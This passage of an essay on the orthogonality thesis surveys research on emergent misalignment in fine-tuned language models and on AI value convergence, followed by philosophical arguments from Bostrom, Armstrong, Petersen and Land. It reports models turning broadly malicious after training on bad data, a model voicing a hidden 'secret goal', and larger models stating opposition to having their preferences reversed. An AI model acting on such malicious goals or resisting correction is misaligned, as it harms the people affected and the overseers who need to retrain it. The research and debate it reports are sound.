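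Some evidence from inside the networks supports this account. Wang and colleagues separated the networks' internal activity into distinct features. One feature, which was most active on quotations from morally dubious characters in pretraining text, became more active in all the misaligned models. Strengthening it made an ordinary GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it made the misaligned models behave better. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) found that similar patterns form early in pretraining and still affect the finished model. In *Story Imprinting* (2026), models fine-tuned only on third-person stories about human characters could take on those characters' traits when acting as the Assistant.

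Villegas-Suarez and colleagues taught their model false versions of 12 recent news events, using either examples generated from instructions to assert the falsehood or examples describing a world in which it was true. For 11 of the 12 events, the second method produced less misalignment. The more the model still represented the true fact after training, the more misaligned it was, which resembles the difference between a person who lies and one who is misinformed.

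Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, dispute the idea that a model trained on harmful data switches to an evil character. They measured how close each of 822 test questions was to that data in the original model's internal representation. After training, questions closer to the data tended to get more evil answers, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and evilness (−1 would be a perfect inverse relationship). Models prompted to be evil showed no such pattern. Presenting the same harmful content as code instead of advice cut the rate of misaligned answers by about half.

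These results are evidence against a complete change of character, but not against a partial one. A person can be honest at home and dishonest at work, and a model could likewise show a bad character mainly in situations that resemble its training. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) also found that the misalignment was broad but uneven, and partly predictable from the model before fine-tuning.

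A third explanation is that bad examples undo the post-training without adding new aims. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) found that a misaligned model assigned harmful answers about the same probability as the pretrained model did before it was trained as an assistant. But Wang and colleagues also tested a version of GPT-4o that had never been trained to refuse harmful requests, and training on bad advice made it broadly misaligned too. The loss of safety training alone is hard to reconcile with this result, though the model had still been trained to be helpful.

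Under all three explanations, models with much the same abilities can behave as either a helpful assistant or a malicious one. This supports the orthogonality thesis, but only for the models and characters that researchers have tried, while the thesis covers "more or less any final goal". A model trained on human text may be much easier to turn into a villain than into a character who wants only to count grains of sand, because fiction and internet forums contain many villains and very few such characters. That would not count against Bostrom's thesis, which is only about which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible.

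It is also unclear whether these models have final goals. Most of the tests record what a model writes in answer to a question, and a model can write about a goal without pursuing it. Marks and colleagues started an answer for Claude Opus 4 with words about not revealing its "secret goal", and the model continued with "making paperclips". They think post-training is very unlikely to have produced that goal, and that the model drew it from familiar stories about dangerous AI. They also leave open whether the network has any agency of its own beyond the Assistant character it plays. On one view it is like an actor with private reasons for playing the part, and on another it is more like a simulator with no purposes.

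### Do more capable models come to share values?

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) found in *Utility Engineering* that models' values become more alike as the models become more capable. If intelligence had no influence on values, one might expect the values of more capable models to vary as much as those of weaker ones.

They asked 23 models to choose between pairs drawn from 500 described outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. They repeated each question and swapped the order of the options. Then they fitted a utility to each outcome, with a mean μ and a variance σ² to allow for inconsistent answers:

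P(x preferred to y) = Φ[(μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²)]

Φ turns the result into a probability using the normal curve. If a holiday has a mean of 1.0, a parrot has a mean of 0.2 and both have a variance of 0.32, the result is Φ(1), which predicts that the model will choose the holiday over the parrot 84 per cent of the time. When the formula predicts a model's choices well, a single ranking can summarize its preferences.

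It did this better for more capable models, as measured by MMLU. The largest models also had fewer cycles, in which a model prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Cycles occurred in less than 1 per cent of triples, compared with a quarter if choices were random. In a separate test with open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named their highest-ranked option more than 60 per cent of the time. The rankings of different models also grew more similar as MMLU scores rose.

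Mazeika and colleagues suspect that the models converge because they learned from overlapping text, so the convergence may not show that intelligence leads to particular values. Companies also tend to fine-tune their models towards similar ideas of a good assistant. If every model had learned the same ranking of options, but weaker models misread questions and picked the wrong option more often, the stronger models' values would look more coherent and more alike even though all the models had the same values.

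| Chance of a wrong pick | Triples that form a cycle | Pairs on which two models agree |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 30% | 21% | 58% |
| 10% | 9% | 82% |
| 1% | 1% | 98% |

The ranking is the same in every row, and only the number of mistakes changes, as it would among pupils of different ability who had studied the same textbook.

To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to compare equally capable models with different training. Some evidence of this kind exists. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) found that text about AI in the pretraining data affected how misaligned models were before any harmful fine-tuning, although all four versions became misaligned after it. Mazeika and colleagues retrained a model to match the preferences of a simulated citizens' assembly, which reduced its political bias, and the effect carried over to new questions. So training can move a model's preferences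 away from the common pattern.

The shared values were not especially benevolent, either. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, and that it valued its own well-being above that of a middle-class American. However, larger models were more opposed to gaining power by coercion. They were also less in favour of having their strongest preferences reversed, which fits Bostrom's argument about goal preservation. This finding came from their answers to questions, not from any attempt to resist retraining.

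### Are the preferences stable?

Coherent choices need not reflect a goal. A program that always picked whichever option came first in the alphabet would never choose in a cycle, and one ranking would predict all its choices. Mazeika and colleagues had better evidence than coherence alone, because they found two patterns that such a program would not show. Larger models valued a gamble at close to the average value of its possible results, and they valued some situations according to how likely those were to lead to good outcomes.

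Newer models also have coherent preferences. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) repeated the procedure on seven of them, including GPT-5.4-mini, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Kimi K2.5, with questions about religions, animals, countries and policies. The fitted rankings predicted choices left out of the fitting with an average accuracy of 94 per cent, and never less than 89 per cent. But the paper argues that a model's stated preferences don't reliably work as incentives, which raises doubts about how the rankings relate to behaviour.

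*LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) argues that the context in which people deploy a model also reshapes its preferences. A model might, for instance, rank outcomes one way in an abstract questionnaire and another way when working as a hospital's booking assistant. The paper reports that the original preferences survived translation into seven languages, rewording and the addition of unrelated text, but those changes affect the form of a question rather than the deployment context. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) cites earlier findings that how consistent a model's values look depends strongly on how researchers ask about them, and that stated preferences often differ from those the model's choices reveal.

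*Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) had models choose actions with uncertain results and inferred their preferences from those choices. The inferred preferences described the models' later actions substantially better than their stated preferences did. Stated rankings are therefore weak evidence of what a model would pursue, and the similarity Mazeika and colleagues found is mostly between stated rankings. Two models that agree about which outcome is better may still act differently when given a task.

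## What critics of orthogonality can draw from these definitions

Tests of language models have not settled whether more capable systems come to share values. Critics and defenders of the orthogonality thesis also argue from the definition of intelligence, and both sides can draw on the definitions that leave goals out.

### What silence about goals allows

None of the four definitions places any condition on a system's goals, so someone who thinks a highly intelligent machine could not spend its existence calculating pi needs a reason that does not come from these definitions. A definition that required good judgement about what is worth doing might exclude the machine just for having that goal.

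This is a good answer to a critic who hopes to refute the thesis by changing the definition, but it doesn't establish the thesis. We can define height without mentioning weight, yet taller people tend to be heavier, and no living adult is two metres tall and weighs 20 kilograms. Bone, muscle and blood connect height with weight, and something about how minds work might connect intelligence with particular goals.

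Defenders of orthogonality therefore need a separate argument that unusual combinations of intelligence and goals are possible, and another that they are likely. Bostrom's thesis concerns only what is possible, but he also writes that it would be easier to create a machine with a simple goal, such as counting grains of sand, than one with human-like values. This second claim needs its own evidence because it is about what engineers can do.

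*A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that people conflate three claims. The first is that intelligence and bad goals can in theory coexist. The second is that there is a substantial chance of unfriendly AI, so caution is wise. The third is that intelligence and motivation are almost unconnected, so aligning AI with human interests is extremely unlikely to succeed. Arguments for the first claim don't support the third. A commenter on another post there, *Orthogonality is expensive*, adds that even if every goal is possible, it doesn't follow that all goals are equally likely or that an artificial general intelligence will have goals at all. This last point is stronger under a goal-free definition of intelligence, because a system without goals can then count as highly intelligent.

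Armstrong offers some evidence about how intelligence and ethics are connected in people. Great scientists have ranged politically from Robert Oppenheimer on the left to John von Neumann on the right, and morally from the humanitarian Charles Darwin to the vindictive Isaac Newton. A few did evil things, such as Shirō Ishii, who ran Japan's biological warfare programme. Armstrong says only that such examples "hint" that intelligence has little effect on ethics.

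The hint is weaker for machines than for people. Bostrom himself describes human minds as a small, tight cluster among all possible minds, in which the philosopher Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill are close neighbours. A coach who studied only professional basketball players might find that the taller ones score no more than the others, although height strongly affects who becomes a professional. In the same way, a connection that is weak among humans could be stronger across a wider range of intelligence. It could equally be absent there, and we can't learn which from a definition of intelligence.

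### Could a better predictor discover morality?

If there are moral truths, a system that keeps getting better at finding things out might find those too. Critics can use this argument whether or not a definition of intelligence includes goals, but it seems especially natural if intelligence consists of learning and prediction.

However, better prediction does not necessarily lead to moral truth. To forecast human behaviour, a system needs information about what people believe is wrong, but not about whether those beliefs are true. It could predict which defendants a jury will condemn without determining whether the jury is right. It could discover moral truths through prediction only if those truths affected what it observes.

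Some moral realists, who hold that there are moral facts independent of anyone's opinion, think these facts affect what happens in the world. They would say that societies gave up slavery partly because slavery is wrong and enough people came to see it. If so, a theory that included the wrongness of slavery might predict moral opinion better than one that left it out. Opponents explain the same history by economics, religion and political campaigning. The critic can therefore only say that a very good predictor might find moral truths if they exist and affect the world.

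The critic must also show that discovering moral facts would change what the system does. *Superintelligence 9* calls this claim the "motivating belief objection" to orthogonality. On Hume's view the objection fails, because beliefs don't motivate anyone without a desire. A woman who learns that the bakery shuts at five will hurry only if she wants bread. A machine could likewise learn that turning people into paperclips is wrong, but this would affect its plans only if it cared about avoiding wrong.

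Some realists reply that moral beliefs differ from beliefs about bakeries because a sincere moral judgement brings at least some motive with it. Suppose a man says that cruelty to animals is wrong, but he feels no reluctance to kick his dog, no discomfort afterwards and no wish to stop anyone else from doing it. We would naturally doubt that he believes it. On this view, a machine that fully understood why cruelty is wrong would have some inclination to avoid it. *The domain of orthogonality* argues that if moral truths motivate in this way, they would rule out a large part of Bostrom's graph of intelligence and goals, contrary to what he claims.

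Bostrom has several answers that do not depend on Hume. First, a stronger desire can outweigh the motive that a moral belief supplies. A gambler may sincerely judge that he ought to go home, feel drawn to the door, and place another bet anyway. A machine with a strong enough desire for paperclips could always be in that position. Second, high intelligence may not require the beliefs that supposedly motivate. Third, he suggests that engineers might build a powerful system so alien that nothing in it corresponds to a human belief or desire.

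The realist can say that the gambler does not fully understand his situation, and that complete understanding would bring a motive strong enough to override his other desires. Bostrom replies that an agent could be flawless at working out how to achieve its goals while lacking whatever faculty full moral understanding requires. A chemist who has never seen colours could use instruments to predict which apples other people will call red. Similarly, a machine without moral insight could predict everything that moral insight leads people to do.

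A realist might insist that this machine is less intelligent because it is missing an important truth. But missing that truth need not affect its predictions, its compression of text or how fast it learns a game. The machine would then be no less intelligent by the goal-free definitions, so on this point they support Bostrom more than his critics. To call the machine less intelligent, critics would have to include moral understanding in the definition, and defenders could then reply that machines without it might still be powerful.

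*The orthogonality thesis is not obviously true* disputes the idea of an overriding desire. Its first reason is that nobody can program values directly into an advanced AI. This fairly describes current methods, but it means only that developers can't be sure what they will get. The language models that became broadly malicious after training on flawed code had goals, or something like them, that nobody programmed in. The post also asks whether an agent 100,000 times smarter than von Neumann would work out that some things aren't worth doing. Perhaps it would, but that conclusion would stop it from making paperclips only if such conclusions can motivate it, which is the point in dispute.

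### Moral arguments that start from agency

Armstrong mentions a different route from reason to morality, proposed by the philosopher Alan Gewirth in *Reason and Morality*. Gewirth argues that any agent acting for a purpose, whatever the purpose, needs freedom and a certain level of well-being to achieve it, so it must regard itself as having a right to both. It claims this right because it is an agent. Other agents can claim it for the same reason, so consistency requires the first agent to respect their freedom and well-being too.

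The weak step is from needing something to having a right to it. A burglar needs darkness, but he can try to get it without thinking that the householder has a duty to switch off the lights. Likewise, a machine could want to keep running without claiming a right that it would then have to extend to others.

The goal-free definitions also remove Gewirth's starting point, because his argument applies to agents with purposes, and a system can be an excellent predictor or compressor without having any. A critic who uses such a definition to deny that intelligence involves goals cannot argue that every intelligent system's goals will lead it to morality.

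Armstrong uses pure prediction to argue for the orthogonality thesis. His example is an Oracle, a superintelligent machine that only gives accurate answers to questions about the world, such as the likely results of a policy. If someone connected it to a human-level AI with any goal, and the AI used its answers to choose actions, the combined system would be superintelligent and have that goal. Anyone who denies the thesis for machines that people could build must therefore also hold that nobody could build an Oracle.

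A critic could reply that a true Oracle would understand morality and refuse to help. That Oracle would have an aim of its own, so the critic would have to explain why nobody could build one without it. People who equate intelligence with prediction would struggle to explain this. Byrnes doubts that a system without rewards could become very capable, which is a more promising reply, but it depends on how learning works and not on moral knowledge.

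### Petersen's argument from learned goals

In *Superintelligence as superethical*, the philosopher Steve Petersen (2016) tries to show, from premises he thinks Bostrom accepts, that a machine would reach ethical goals while working out what its own goal means. He avoids the dispute over whether moral facts motivate.

He begins with the paperclip maximizer. Even its goal is hard to state exactly, because it is unclear whether staples count, or clips 20 nanometres long, or clips in a computer simulation. If a paperclip must have some chance of holding paper, the machine has a reason to leave some paper in the world, and some people to use it. Programmers could settle only a few of these questions in advance, so a machine with any but the simplest goal will have to learn what its goal is.

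Learning a final goal looks impossible, however. If the machine changes its goal because the old one fell short of some standard, meeting that standard was its final goal all along. If it changes the goal for no reason, it has not learned anything. Petersen calls this Hume's dilemma.

Petersen answers that people can make a vague goal more specific. Ebenezer Scrooge, the miser in *A Christmas Carol*, may always have wanted to be happy and discovered that generosity makes him happier than money. He looks for the version of his goal that fits best with his other desires and beliefs. In a later paper, *Machines learning values* (2020), Petersen compares this with a machine that Bostrom imagines, whose fixed goal is to realize the values written down in a sealed envelope. As the machine learns about the person who wrote them, its guesses about the contents change while its goal stays the same.

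Petersen next argues that a coherent agent must be able to cooperate with its future selves, using an example from the philosopher Sharon Street. A woman called Hortense, like Parfit's imaginary man, doesn't care about pain on future Tuesdays. To save a little on anaesthetic, she books a painful operation for a Tuesday. She knows she will be horrified when the day comes and will cancel, so she has to consider hiring thugs to drag her to the hospital.

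Software can copy, split and merge, so for a machine there may be no sharp difference between a future self and a descendant that carries on its goal. Petersen concludes that a machine should see itself as part of a chain of agents connected by their goals. He extends the chain back to the machine's designers, who set it going for a purpose just as it sets its successors going. He argues that their purpose, which was presumably to get useful paperclips, should therefore guide the machine in interpreting its own goal.

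The designer might have built the machine for revenge, but her goals also trace back to other people, and the machine would find no sharp line between her goals and theirs. It would therefore look for the most coherent combination of everyone's goals. Petersen argues that this is very close to ethical reasoning, and that a superintelligence would be extremely good at it.

### Where the argument breaks down

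The step from successors back to predecessors is the weakest. An agent has a reason to pass its goal on to its successors, because they will help to achieve it. Respecting its predecessors' intentions doesn't advance that goal unless the goal is already to do what they intended. People know that evolution shaped their desires in ways that led to reproduction, and many use contraception without any sense of betraying a predecessor. Petersen himself denied in 2020 that reproduction is the one true final goal of human beings. A machine could likewise understand why its makers wanted paperclips without being bound by their reasons.

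The envelope machine would care what its makers meant only because someone had given it the goal of finding out. If it turned out well, that would be due partly to the choice of goal and partly to what was in the envelope.

The demand for coherence doesn't choose the right goals either. In 2016 Petersen conceded that there could be a thoroughly coherent Caligula who wants as much suffering in the world as possible. His later paper contains an example that shows how much coherence leaves open. It imagines scores for the two universities between which the decision theorist Howard Raiffa once had to choose:

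| | Research | Comfort | Culture | Total with weights 5, 3 and 2 | Total with weights 3, 3 and 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Harvard | 7 | 8 | 4 | 67 | 61 |
| Columbia | 5 | 6 | 9 | 61 | 69 |

Both sets of weights are consistent, but they lead to different jobs. Petersen believes some ways of combining values really are better than others, because people worry about getting such decisions right. Some ways may be better for Raiffa, whose happiness depends on which job he takes, but that gives no reason to think a machine combining everyone's goals will weigh them fairly. A machine that gave paperclips a weight of 99 and all human wishes together a weight of 1 could still be coherent.

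Petersen also warns that a learning system that can revise its goals in the light of its beliefs may come to prefer whichever goal is easiest to satisfy, like the fox who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. He calls this "thinkful wishing", the reverse of wishful thinking. A machine told to make people happy might settle on an interpretation of happiness that it has already achieved. Since ethical goals are often hard to satisfy, this tendency can lead a system away from them.

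Petersen put the chance that superintelligences will automatically be ethical at about 30 per cent. He said that each of his claims was plausible but that all of them together were much less so. Six independent claims, each with a probability of 82 per cent, would have a joint probability of about 30 per cent. He also admitted that his argument does not cover a machine with a goal simple enough to program directly, such as making paperclips of an exact alloy, shape and size. By 2020 he was calling the comfort he had offered "pretty cold" and proposing that designers build a good goal out of many simple rewards, which would be unnecessary if intelligence alone made a machine friendly.

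Critics can still point out that if a machine has to learn what its goal means, its ability to learn affects what it ends up pursuing. Jessica Taylor, who used to work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, similarly argues in *The obliqueness thesis* that an agent doesn't divide neatly into beliefs that improve with intelligence and values that are unaffected by them. A child who wants to please Father Christmas can't keep exactly that goal after finding out that he doesn't exist. Greater intelligence may therefore change or eliminate some goals, which is a reason to doubt that intelligence and goals vary independently in practice. But the discovery doesn't make the child choose the kindest new goal. She may want to please her parents, collect as many presents as she can or expose the fraud.

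### Land's pursuit of intelligence for its own sake

Nick Land, a philosopher who wrote about technology and politics on his blog *Xenosystems*, thinks intelligence does favour one goal, which is more intelligence. He doesn't expect the result to be kind to humans and doesn't regard this as an objection.

Land's own definition of intelligence mentions no goal. According to Taylor's *Book review xenosystems*, Land sees intelligence as the production of "local extropy", meaning a reduction of disorder in one place, by a system that corrects its behaviour according to its performance. Measuring performance already requires some standard. And even if intelligence is the ability to create order, it doesn't follow that an intelligent system wants more of it, any more than a definition of physical strength implies that strong people want to be stronger.

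Land fills this gap partly with an argument from competition. Bostrom and Omohundro treat self-protection, resources and greater ability as means that help with almost any goal. Land thinks they are the only final goals that matter, because nature has never produced a final value except by exaggerating a means. In his view, a machine that works to increase its own intelligence will defeat one held back by some outside purpose.

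Suppose a machine that puts all its capacity into improving itself doubles that capacity every year. A rival that uses a tenth of its capacity to make paperclips grows by a factor of only 1.9 a year. After ten years, the first machine has 1,024 times its original capacity and the second has 613 times. But a third machine whose goal is to make paperclips could put off making any until it had no rivals left. Until then, it would grow as fast as the first, because improving itself would serve its goal. Competition therefore puts a machine at a disadvantage if it diverts capacity from growth too early, whatever its final goal is.

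If the rivals never disappeared, the third machine might never make a paperclip, like the agent that never pulls its lever because waiting one more step is always better. Its final goal would still be paperclips, so the orthogonality thesis would hold. But under endless competition, that goal would make no difference to anyone else, and Land would be right about how such machines behave.

Land's supporters can answer that keeping a goal uses resources, because a machine has to keep working out what counts as a paperclip as its understanding of physics changes. If this reduced its yearly growth factor by 1 per cent, it would have 90 per cent of its rival's capacity after ten years and 37 per cent after a hundred. The 1 per cent is invented, and nobody knows the real figure. Thinking uses resources too. A machine that wanted intelligence for its own sake would keep adding more after it had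 stopped being useful, and might lose to one that stopped at that point. Bacteria have competed successfully for billions of years with very little intelligence.

Land also argues against goal preservation. Its defenders point out that Gandhi would refuse a pill that made him want to kill people. Land imagines a pill that would make Gandhi vastly more intelligent but might change his values in ways he can't foresee. Land holds that refusing this pill puts some fixed value above thinking, and that nobody can defend this by argument, because anyone who argues already accepts the authority of thought.

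This is a mistake, because someone can use reason without wanting as much of it as possible. A man can think carefully about whether to spend another hour on his tax return and decide to go to bed. Gandhi can reason that the pill might turn him into a murderer, judge that risk by what he cares about now, and decline. He could also look for a safer way to become smarter, such as a weaker pill that he could stop taking.

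Taylor's review is more sympathetic to Land. She thinks he defeats a crude view on which intelligence should simply serve existing human values, because people have to elaborate and modify those values by thinking before they apply to the real universe. She adds that more technical versions of orthogonality are mostly about machines rather than human beings. Like Petersen's argument, Land's is strongest against people who assume goals will stay fixed while everything else improves. It doesn't show that no intelligent system could pursue anything else.

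### Doing without the word "intelligence"

A defender of the thesis can avoid many of these arguments by giving up the word "intelligence". Armstrong says that the word has too many connotations and that "efficiency" would be a better term, which he explains, citing a 2011 paper by Wang, as the ability to solve problems effectively with limited knowledge and resources. He keeps "intelligence" only because it is well established. He cares whether an agent can achieve its goals in general situations, not whether its inner workings fit a particular definition. Muehlhauser took much the same position in his exchange with Wang.

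Armstrong's version differs from Wang's in requiring an efficient agent to succeed, whereas Wang counts a reasonable attempt as adaptive even if it fails. The change suits Armstrong's purpose, since people have more to fear from a machine that succeeds than from one that makes reasonable attempts.

The new name also makes the opposing view somewhat less appealing. Armstrong observes that it sounds plausible that all rational beings would follow the same morality, but ridiculous that all superefficient algorithms would accomplish the same task. He quotes an online commentator who asked how good at chess a computer would have to be before it started feeding the hungry. The contrast shows that much of the view's appeal came from the word "rational", though a critic could say that the new name only replaces one set of associations with another. Chess programs don't learn about hunger, and a system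 that understood people well might be a different case.

Bostrom gives the more important reason for the narrow definition, which is that skill in reaching ends helps predict how a system will behave. A machine could fail every philosophical standard of wisdom and still be very powerful. If critics prove that "true" intelligence includes moral understanding, a powerful machine without that understanding would not count as intelligent, but there would be just as much reason to worry about it.

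The renaming reply succeeds, but anyone who uses it must accept that, if the risk comes from the ability to achieve goals, a high score on a test of something else is not direct evidence of that risk. The program that holds the Hutter Prize record can only compress a file and restore it. Monty can recognize a mug but has no way to pick one up. A system that solves new grid puzzles after three examples has learned efficiently, but the puzzles don't involve opponents, money or problems that develop over several weeks. A critic can accept that such scores are rising fast and still ask how much better the systems have become at achieving goals.

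Defenders can point to indirect evidence that language models that compress text better also tend to do better on a wide range of tasks, and that a simple search program can turn a good predictor into something that pursues a goal. Finding out how far prediction or quick learning lets a system control events requires experiments in which systems have to act. ARC-AGI-3 comes closer to this than the other tests of goal-free definitions, but only in small games with aims that its designers picked.
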